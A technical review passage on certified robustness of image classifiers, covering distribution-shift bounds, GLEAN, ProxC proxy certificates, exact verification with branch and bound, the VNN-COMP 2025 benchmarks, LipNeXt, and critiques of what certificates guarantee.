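Emmanouilidis and colleagues don't estimate ε, which would be hard because it depends on the unknown density of real features in 128 dimensions. They instead report the results of Mardia's test, a standard check from 1970. It measures each class's skewness (how lopsided the data are) and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are), and a class fails if either would be unlikely in a Gaussian sample. Every class in both datasets passed, with an average "score" of 0.027 on CIFAR-10 and 0.014 on ImageNet.

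The paper doesn't define these scores. If they are p-values, at least half of the CIFAR-10 classes and 72% of the ImageNet classes would fail at the usual 5% threshold. The perfect pass rate is odd whatever the scores mean, because a well-calibrated test at that threshold should reject about 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by chance even if all of them are exactly Gaussian. The test may have used a much lower threshold or been too weak to detect much.

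Passing Mardia's test would not limit ε anyway. Suppose a feature takes the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. It has the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis as a standard Gaussian, but its KL divergence from that Gaussian is infinite. The test also compares each class with its own sample mean and covariance, so it can't detect errors in the fitted mean and covariance. In the example with ε = 0.64, every class is exactly Gaussian and would normally pass.

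ε can also be large when almost no certified accuracy is lost. Suppose one vector in a thousand lies 100 standard deviations from where the mixture puts it, and the rest fit perfectly. Certified accuracy can change by at most 0.1 percentage points, but ε is about 5 nats, so the bound guarantees nothing. Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich (2012) point out in *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L_1 balls* that no general inequality bounds KL divergence from above in terms of total variation distance.

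### Measuring certified accuracy directly

A much simpler way to measure a classifier's performance on real data is to count how many held-out pictures (ones not used to build it) the method certifies with the correct label. At 95% confidence, the Hoeffding formula in the first section gives a margin of error of about ±1.4 points with 10,000 pictures and ±6 points with 500. The KL bound could match ±1.4 points only if ε were below 0.0004.

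This measurement assumes nothing about the shape of the data, only that the test pictures are independent draws from the population of interest. It also takes labels into account, unlike the KL bound. But it relies on the method's certificates without checking them, so it can't show whether GENELLIPS has underestimated a Lipschitz constant.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose when the measured share is close to 0% or 100%. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that the kl inequality, which uses the KL divergence between two biased coins, is always at least as tight. If a method certifies 25 of 500 pictures correctly, Hoeffding's interval runs from below zero to 11%, while the kl inequality gives 2.8% to 8.1%.

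The KL bound is still useful as theory. It shows that a small enough departure from a Gaussian mixture can't cause a large drop in certified accuracy, which is a reason to train encoders to produce latent distributions close to one.

The first line of its proof has a more practical use because it holds for any two distributions, including those of the test pictures and the pictures a deployed system will receive. If 5% of the deployed pictures come from a new kind of camera and the rest are like the test set, the total variation distance is at most 0.05, so certified accuracy can fall by at most five percentage points. This bound also works for labelled pictures and doesn't require estimating a density.

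### When the data change

Larger changes can be far more damaging. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) showed this with Colored-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in red or green. The classifier has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour is a good guide to the right answer in the training data, but the relationship is reversed in the test data.

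A smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 got only 21% of the coloured test digits right, much worse than guessing, but 72% of ordinary digits without colour. Its average certified radius was 0.07 with colour and 0.37 without. The certificates were still valid, but many certified the stability of wrong answers because the classifier had learned to rely on colour.

Suppose colour agrees with the label for 90% of the training digits and 10% of the test digits. A classifier that uses only colour then falls from 90% accuracy to 10%. The total variation distance between the two distributions of colour and label is 0.8, so this drop is the largest that the bound allows.

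Qiao and colleagues tried to prevent such losses with GLEAN, a system that trains an encoder to ignore features whose relationship to the label varies. It needs training data from several domains, such as sets of digits in which colour is a more or less reliable guide. Its loss is the sum over domains d of

R_d + λ · (dR_d/dw at w = 1)².

R_d is the average prediction loss in domain d, and w is a number that multiplies the classifier's outputs. If the encoder keeps the colour, the w that minimises the loss is larger, making the outputs more confident, in a domain where colour is reliable than in one where it is less reliable. The derivative then can't be zero in both domains, so the penalty pushes the encoder to drop colour.

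GLEAN adds noise to the latent vector, so it certifies a radius in latent space. It builds the encoder from layers that never increase distances, so the encoder's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 and the same radius is also valid for the input image. GENELLIPS lacks this guarantee because it estimates the constant from samples.

At each radius, the table compares GLEAN with the best of four smoothing methods: Gaussian augmentation, SmoothAdv, MACER and consistency regularization. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to detect smiles, and hair colour is the misleading clue. DomainNet contains pictures of objects whose backgrounds vary between domains. All methods used σ = 0.12.

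| Test data | Best smoothing method, radius 0.25 | GLEAN, radius 0.25 | Best smoothing method, radius 0.45 | GLEAN, radius 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 10.5% | 53.2% | 10.3% | 38.6% |
| CelebA | 26% | 51% | 20% | 38% |
| DomainNet | 28% | 43% | 27% | 23% |

The gains are large except at the biggest radius on DomainNet. On that dataset, consistency regularization had a certified accuracy of 27% at every radius from 0 to 0.45, which suggests it gave nearly every picture the same answer. The CelebA and DomainNet figures are all whole percentages, so each test may have used only 100 pictures. With that few, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about ±14 points.

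The comparison is stronger evidence for training classifiers to ignore misleading cues than for GLEAN's certification method. None of the four smoothing methods is designed to ignore such cues, and GLEAN did much worse on Colored-MNIST without its penalty.

GLEAN's theorems are weaker than the paper suggests. They state that two pictures from different domains get the same answer and the same latent radius if the encoder gives them the same latent vector, which is true of any classifier that takes only the latent vector as input. Certified accuracy carries over to a new domain only if the encoder has isolated the features that determine the label, and if those features predict the label equally well there. The first condition has to be tested by experiment, and the paper assumes the second. The theorem that converts the radius also mistakenly defines the smoothed classifier with noise added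 to the picture, whereas the argument and the experiments require noise added to the latent vector.

### Proxy certificates

In all these methods, each certificate applies to a particular picture, even where a bound describes the average. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives up this pointwise guarantee to save computation. Its system, ProxC, replaces the certificate with a proxy, a fast-to-compute rule that approves or rejects each answer. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves an answer that an attack has changed. ProxC limits the probability of a false approval, averaged over future pictures, to a chosen tolerance τ, such as 5%.

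The proxy adds noise to the picture once, runs the network, and approves the answer if its score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, ProxC uses conformal risk control, a general method for keeping an average error rate below a target. It has three steps:

1. Collect n unlabelled clean pictures that the network was not trained on, and run ordinary randomized smoothing on each one.
2. For a given threshold, count the pictures k that the proxy approves but smoothing does not certify.
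3. Choose the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − r/σ).

The count in step 2 covers every possible false approval, because no attack within radius r can change the answer for a picture that smoothing certifies. Step 3 adds 1 to count the next, unseen picture as a failure.

The right-hand side is stricter than τ because the calibration pictures are clean, but an attacker may alter future ones. The proxy adds Gaussian noise, so the smoothing theorem also limits how far an attacker can raise its probability of approval. If that probability is β for the clean picture, it is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + r/σ) for the altered one. This function is concave in β, so the limit also holds for averages over pictures, and the increase it allows exactly cancels the reduction in step 3.

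For τ = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the target is 2.7%. With 500 calibration pictures, the proxy may approve at most 12 that smoothing does not certify. The target shrinks quickly as r grows. At r = 0.5, it is 0.41%, and calibration requires at least 244 pictures. At r = 0.75, calibration requires about 1,200 pictures, and with fewer the proxy rejects everything.

The table shows the results on 2,048 ImageNet pictures at radius 0.14.

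| Method | Guarantee | Pictures certified or approved | Network runs per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | pointwise | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | population | 56.11% | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if the proxy rejects | population | 72.35% | 829 |

Zargarbashi and colleagues report an error of 2.29%, the share of all pictures that the proxy approved but smoothing could not certify. This equals the difference between 72.35% and 70.06%. Not all of these are real failures, since smoothing is incomplete and some of the pictures may be robust. When the researchers attacked CIFAR-10 pictures at radius 0.12, the proxy falsely approved only 0.7% of them.

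When only correct labels count, smoothing certified 56.1% of the ImageNet pictures and the proxy approved 48.5%. LipNeXt, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, certified 41.2% at this radius, but it needed only a single run and gave a pointwise guarantee, which is stronger than the proxy's.

The paper's headline figure is a 1,950-fold reduction in certification runs, but this leaves out the 50 runs that choose the label. With those included, the reduction is 39-fold for the proxy alone and 2.4-fold with smoothing as a fallback. At radius 0.5, only 29% of pictures pass with the proxy, compared with 55% with smoothing, and the fallback version saves only about a quarter of the runs.

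The 5% limit on false approvals is a share of all pictures, not of the approved ones. If a proxy approved only 10% of pictures, half of its approvals could be false without breaking the guarantee. The risk also varies between classes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, smoothing could not certify 12% of the approved deer, compared with 4% of the approved ships. The limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the error with a single set can exceed it. In one ImageNet test with no attack, the error was 5.8%.

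The proof also has two gaps. First, it treats the proxy as the same function before and after an attack, but the algorithm checks the score of whichever label the system returns, and a successful attack changes that label. An attacker could switch to a label that is less common among the noisy copies but gets higher scores, which calibration would not have counted. Checking the highest score of any label would close this gap. Second, the proof assumes that the label is the smoothed classifier's true answer, but the system takes a vote over only 50 noisy copies, and near the edge of the certified radius the result can differ from that answer.

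ProxC assumes that the clean versions of future pictures are exchangeable with the calibration pictures, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. An attacker may alter any picture within the radius but may not choose which pictures arrive. Someone who submitted only deer, or only pictures that score just above the threshold, could push the rate of false approvals above the limit. The attacker also must not know the noise in advance. The system draws new noise for every query, so someone who can submit the same altered picture repeatedly gets a new chance of approval each time.

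If the clean pictures change, the guarantee no longer applies, and neither does accuracy measured on an old test set. Running smoothing on a few hundred recent clean pictures can then recalibrate ProxC without labels.

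## How far these certificates fall short of exact guarantees

A sound certificate can still be much smaller than it needs to be. Cullen and colleagues define the exact robust radius at an input x as the distance to the nearest input that the classifier F labels differently:

r*(x) = inf{‖x′ − x‖ : F(x′) ≠ F(x)}.

Here inf means the greatest lower bound of these distances. No sound method can certify a radius larger than r*, and a complete method certifies every radius below it.

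The interval example from the section on training shows where smoothing loses radius. The base classifier returns "cat" between −1 and 1 and "dog" everywhere else, the input is 0, and σ = 1. The classifier then labels a noisy copy of the input "cat" 68.3% of the time.

| Quantity at input 0 | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact radius of the base classifier | 1.00 |
| Exact radius of the smoothed classifier | 0.93 |
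| Certified radius from the exact probability | 0.48 |
| Certified radius from 100,000 noisy copies | 0.46 |
| Certified radius from 100 noisy copies | 0.05 |

Most of the gap between the certified radius and the exact one comes from reducing the whole classifier to one probability. A half-space whose boundary is 0.48 from the input also contains 68.3% of the noise, so the smoothing theorem cannot certify a larger radius from that probability alone. Estimating the probability from 100,000 noisy copies shrinks the certified radius only a little further, but using 100 copies removes nearly all of it.

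The base classifier and the smoothed classifier have different exact radii, and either can be larger. Suppose the base classifier also returned "dog" between 0.01 and 0.02. Its exact radius would shrink from 1 to 0.01, but the radius certified from the exact probability would fall only from 0.48 to 0.46. A smoothing certificate therefore applies only to the smoothed classifier's vote, not to the base classifier's own prediction.

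### Exact verification of a two-neuron network

Exact verification works on the network itself and is easiest for networks built from weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose the input is a single number u, and the network has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(u), h₂ = ReLU(u − 0.5), margin = 1 + h₁ − 2h₂.

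The network predicts "cat" when the margin is positive. The margin is 1 for u ≤ 0, rises to 1.5 at u = 0.5, and falls to zero at u = 2, so the exact radius at u = 0 is 2.

A verifier can't read this off a graph when there are thousands of inputs. It instead looks for the smallest margin within the allowed distance, say 1.8. Mixed-integer programming does this by giving each neuron a switch a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For the second neuron, u − 0.5 lies between −2.3 and 1.3, and the constraints are

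h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ u − 0.5, h₂ ≤ 1.3a, h₂ ≤ u − 0.5 + 2.3(1 − a).

When a = 1, the constraints force h₂ to equal u − 0.5, and when a = 0, they force it to be zero. All the constraints are linear except the requirement that a be a whole number.

Branch and bound first drops that requirement, because a problem with only linear constraints is easy to solve. The solver can then cheat by choosing u = 0, a = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.65, which gives a margin of −0.3. No real input produces these values, so this proves nothing. The method therefore splits the problem in two:

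- If the second neuron is off, h₂ = 0 and the margin is at least 1.
- If it is on, u is at least 0.5 and the margin is 2 − u, which is at least 0.2.

Both bounds are positive, so no input within 1.8 changes the answer. If the distance were 2.1, the margin in the second case would reach −0.1 at u = 2.1, which is a real counterexample. Given enough time, the method always either proves that the answer can't change or finds a counterexample, apart from ties and rounding.

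Cheaper methods certify less of the same network:

| Method | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Margin divided by the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants (3.16) | 0.32 |
| Margin divided by the exact Lipschitz constant (1) | 1.0 |
| Linear constraints without branching | 1.5 |
| Branch and bound | 2.0 |

Even with the exact Lipschitz constant, the margin method certifies only half the true radius in this example, because it assumes that the margin falls at its maximum rate from the start. An estimated constant, including the one CLEVER uses, can be too small, which makes the radius too large. The slope here is zero for every negative input, so if all the sampled points were negative, the estimate would be zero and would put no limit on the radius.

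### Why the cost grows, and how large a network can be

A network of n neurons, each either on or off, has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. A verifier doesn't need to check both states of a neuron that stays on or stays off throughout the allowed region, but fewer neurons stay fixed as the radius grows.

Good bounds also make many branches unnecessary, but no known method is fast on every network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that turns logical formulas called 3-SAT formulas into small ReLU networks. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A method that verified every ReLU network quickly could therefore quickly determine whether any given 3-SAT formula can be satisfied, which no known algorithm can do.

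The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics card and combines them with branch and bound. For smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming. The table shows some of the networks in the competition.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 150,528 |
| Image generators joined to a second network | up to 68 million | 5 |
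| Classifiers of indoor objects | up to 7.4 million | 5,376 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |

Parameter counts alone are misleading, because the generators are large but have only five inputs, and some of the VGG16 tasks let the attacker change just one pixel. VGG16 and the transformers were in an extended track. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN had the best score on all 16 benchmarks when the organizers allowed for small rounding differences, so it solved at least some tasks on each benchmark, including the ones with the 7.4-million-parameter classifiers.

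This is a large advance on 2019, when Cohen and colleagues put the limit of exact methods at about 100,000 activations. But the transformers had only two or three layers and about 60% clean accuracy. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these tasks, had also already removed the easiest images and most of those with known adversarial examples. By comparison, the adapter method smoothed a transformer with 304 million parameters.

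In the transformer tasks, every pixel value can change by up to 1/255. The largest ℓ2 ball inside that region has a radius of only 0.004, so these results can't be compared directly with the ℓ2 certificates in earlier sections.

An exact method also needs correct code. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. α,β-CROWN had no wrong results, but second-placed NeuralSAT had five that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that worked on one computer and failed on another because of rounding. When they accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, the number of faulty results rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for another tool, CORA.

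### LipNeXt: a network with a known Lipschitz constant

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives only a loose upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network. *LipNeXt*, published in January 2026, describes a network in which no layer can increase distances, so the product is at most 1. Most of its layers preserve distances exactly, which keeps the bound close to the network's true constant.

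The main building block is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. The network stores a vector of features for each position in the picture, and each block transforms these vectors in five steps:

1. Add a learned number to each position's features, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply each vector by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a sixteenth of the features one position to the left, and equal shares to the right, up and down. The remaining three quarters stay where they are.
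4. Multiply by the transpose of R, then by another orthogonal matrix M, and add a constant vector.
5. Replace three quarters of the features with their absolute values.

The shifts replace convolutions, the weighted sums of neighbouring pixels used in most image networks. After the last block, the network squares each feature's values, adds them up over all positions and takes the square root, so a feature with values 3 and 4 at two positions becomes 5. This step cannot increase distances either.

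If the list of class scores moves by at most 1 per unit of input distance, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 per unit. A margin of 0.71 between the top two scores then certifies a radius of 0.5.

The paper justifies the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution preserves distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The proof relies on an unproved equality, and the theorem fails for very small images. For example, in an image four pixels wide whose edges wrap around, a row of weights ½, ½, ½ and −½ also preserves distances. The theorem holds when the convolution is less than about half as wide as the image, which covers normal use. The certificate requires only the converse, that shifts preserve distances, which is correct.

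Ordinary training would soon make the matrices non-orthogonal. *LipNeXt* keeps them orthogonal by updating each matrix X to X·exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A, which makes exp(A) a rotation. Computing exp(A) exactly is slow, so for the smallest steps the method uses I + A + A²/2. It corrects the accumulated error by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data.

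The guarantee is deterministic in exact arithmetic, but the paper does not bound the rounding error. A network with 32 blocks performs 64 matrix multiplications. If each one stretched distances by 0.1%, the true Lipschitz constant would be about 1.07 and every certified radius would be about 7% too large.

### Accuracy and cost of LipNeXt

On CIFAR-10, the 256-million-parameter version has a clean accuracy of 85.0% and a certified accuracy of 73.2% at radius 0.14 and 43.3% at 0.42. A version a quarter of the size has a higher certified accuracy at 0.42 (45.9%) because the larger one overfits. Adding images generated by a diffusion model to the training set solves the overfitting. With these images, a 512-million-parameter version reaches a clean accuracy of 92.7% and a certified accuracy of 81.7% at 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42.

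The largest version on ImageNet has 2 billion parameters. When trained for a radius of 1.0, it certifies 22.4% of images at that radius, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier network of this kind, but its clean accuracy is only 41.0%. A separate model trained for a radius of 0.14 reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. That is only half a point above an earlier network with 86 million parameters, though the earlier network also trained on generated images.

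Certification takes one forward pass and a subtraction. The paper doesn't report the time for that pass, but the training speed gives an upper limit. Training the largest model once through ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures takes 17.8 minutes on eight H100 graphics cards. That is about 7 milliseconds of one card's time per picture, including the backward pass, which certification doesn't need. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify a picture in 2019, on a much older card.

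| Method | Guarantee | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | Network runs per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | deterministic | 68.6% to 81.7% | 22.4% | 1 |
| Randomized smoothing, 2019 | high-probability | 61% | 37% | 100,000 |
| DensePure | high-probability | 76.6% | 67.0% | 4 million |
| GENELLIPS | estimated | 84.5% | 45.7% | 1, plus the estimate of L |

LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 entry is a range because its published radii, 0.14 and 0.28, lie on either side of 0.25. LipNeXt is competitive at small radii, but even the first smoothed classifiers did better on ImageNet at radius 1.0. DensePure and GENELLIPS also benefit from large pretrained networks, so the table compares whole systems, not just certificates.

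Smoothing can greatly reduce the risk of a false certificate without many more noisy copies. With 100,000 copies, σ = 0.5 and 90% of the votes, cutting the risk from 0.1% to one in a billion reduces the certified radius only from 0.63 to 0.62. The largest certifiable radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.53σ. *LipNeXt*'s claim that lowering the risk takes many more copies is therefore too strong. The paper also argues that even a 0.1% risk makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, but the number of network runs smoothing needs is a much better argument for LipNeXt.

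### How loose smoothing certificates are in practice

Nobody can compute the exact radius of a smoothed ImageNet classifier, but an attack can put an upper limit on it. Cohen and colleagues took images that their classifier (σ = 0.25) labelled correctly and certified at some radius R, then searched for adversarial examples beyond R. The attack succeeded on 17% of the images within 1.5R and on 53% within 2R.

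The certificate covers at least half the exact radius for 53% of the pictures, and at least two-thirds for 17%. For those 53%, a better certificate could not more than double the certified radius unless the classifier itself changed. For the other 47%, it is unclear whether the classifier is robust beyond 2R or the attack missed an adversarial example within that distance.

Measuring more about the base classifier can close some of the remaining gap. In the interval example, the certificate was only 0.48 because a half-space could also get 68.3% of the votes. If we also count votes with σ = 0.5, the interval gets 95.4% of them but that half-space would get only 82.9%, so the second count rules it out.

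By the Neyman–Pearson argument used to prove the smoothing theorem, the interval from −1 to 1 contains more of the narrower noise cloud than any other region that contains 68.3% of the wider one. The two probabilities therefore determine the base classifier except on sets with zero probability, and the certificate rises to the exact value of 0.93.

Real networks are not this simple, and both counts have sampling error. Still, methods that sample from two noise distributions certify larger radii for the same smoothed classifier. They change only the certificate, so they don't affect clean accuracy.

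### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Even an exact radius would not fully establish that a classifier is secure. Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, partly because attackers need not measure their changes by the norm the certificate uses. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r also covers every perturbation whose absolute changes add up to less than r, but it guarantees very little against an attacker who can change every value slightly (see the section on the smoothed classifier).

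Rotations and shifts of a picture fall outside all these limits unless they are tiny. Certificates for such changes exist, but some cover only very small ones. One benchmark in the 2025 verification competition tests whether a classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees.

A radius is also hard to interpret without knowing the data. Cullen and colleagues point out that a ball of radius 2 might contain every other picture in a dataset or none of them. They want researchers to report how the radius compares with the distances between real inputs, and how much memory and time certification takes.

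### What a certificate reveals to an attacker

An attacker can use a certificate to narrow the search for adversarial examples. If the radius is 0.5, any search within that distance will fail, so the attacker can start just outside it. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

This advice matters less under the threat model used for most certificates, where the attacker knows the network and the noise distribution and can compute the radius by running CERTIFY. It matters when the attacker can only submit images and read the labels. Publishing a tight certificate helps that attacker more than publishing a loose one, because the nearest adversarial example lies close to the edge of the ball when the certificate is tight.

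### When the input may already be altered

A classifier given an altered picture can issue a valid certificate for the attacker's label. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate currently gives a user reliable information. They would treat the radius as a rough indicator of risk, alongside other checks and human review.

If the attacker's budget is known, a system can still use certificates to block successful attacks. Suppose attackers can move a picture by at most 0.5, and the received picture has a certified radius of 0.6. The original must lie inside the certified ball, so the classifier would have given it the same label. A system that refuses every picture with a certified radius of 0.5 or less therefore refuses every successful attack within the budget, apart from the small risk of a false certificate.

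A system that refuses pictures whose smoothing radius is below the attacker's budget will also refuse some correct answers. Ignoring sampling error, moving a picture by 0.5 can reduce its radius by up to 0.5. With a budget of 0.5, a clean picture with a radius of 1.1 will still pass after any attack, but one with a radius of 0.9 may drop to 0.4 and be refused. The share of pictures guaranteed to be both classified correctly and accepted is therefore the certified accuracy at twice the budget. For the 2019 ImageNet classifiers, that is 37% at a radius of 1.0, compared with 49% at 0.5.

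Zhang and colleagues base their detector on the same reasoning. An altered picture that has just crossed a boundary must have a small margin, so the detector refuses pictures whose margin is below a threshold set by the budget and the Lipschitz constant. It provably refuses every successful attack within the budget if the constant is valid, but if the constant is an estimate, the proof covers only some refusals.

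The false alarm rate can be very high. On a standard CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.5, one version of the detector rejected 93.6% of clean images. When the network was adversarially trained, the detector rejected 32.2% and still caught at least 99% of the attacks. For a vision transformer on ImageNet with a budget of only 0.1, the false alarm rate was 3.6%.

None of this helps if the attacker exceeds the perturbation budget or if the classifier would have misclassified the original image. A system that refuses to classify some images also needs a fallback for them, such as a human reviewer or, in a self-driving car, a safe stop.

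### Replies to the critique

Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is still better than none, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. They also consider the objection that certification is still a research tool for specialists, who understand its limits. They answer that people without technical training will eventually rely on these systems and may overestimate what a certificate covers.

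Their concern is reasonable, but their evidence for it is indirect. They draw a parallel with differential privacy, where formal guarantees can become advertising material, but do not document a case in which a robustness certificate made a deployed system less secure. Developers can also reduce the risk by stating the norm, the radius and the type of guarantee when they present a certificate. A certificate that relies on an estimated Lipschitz constant needs the clearest warning, because it can fail even against an attacker who stays within the stated limits.
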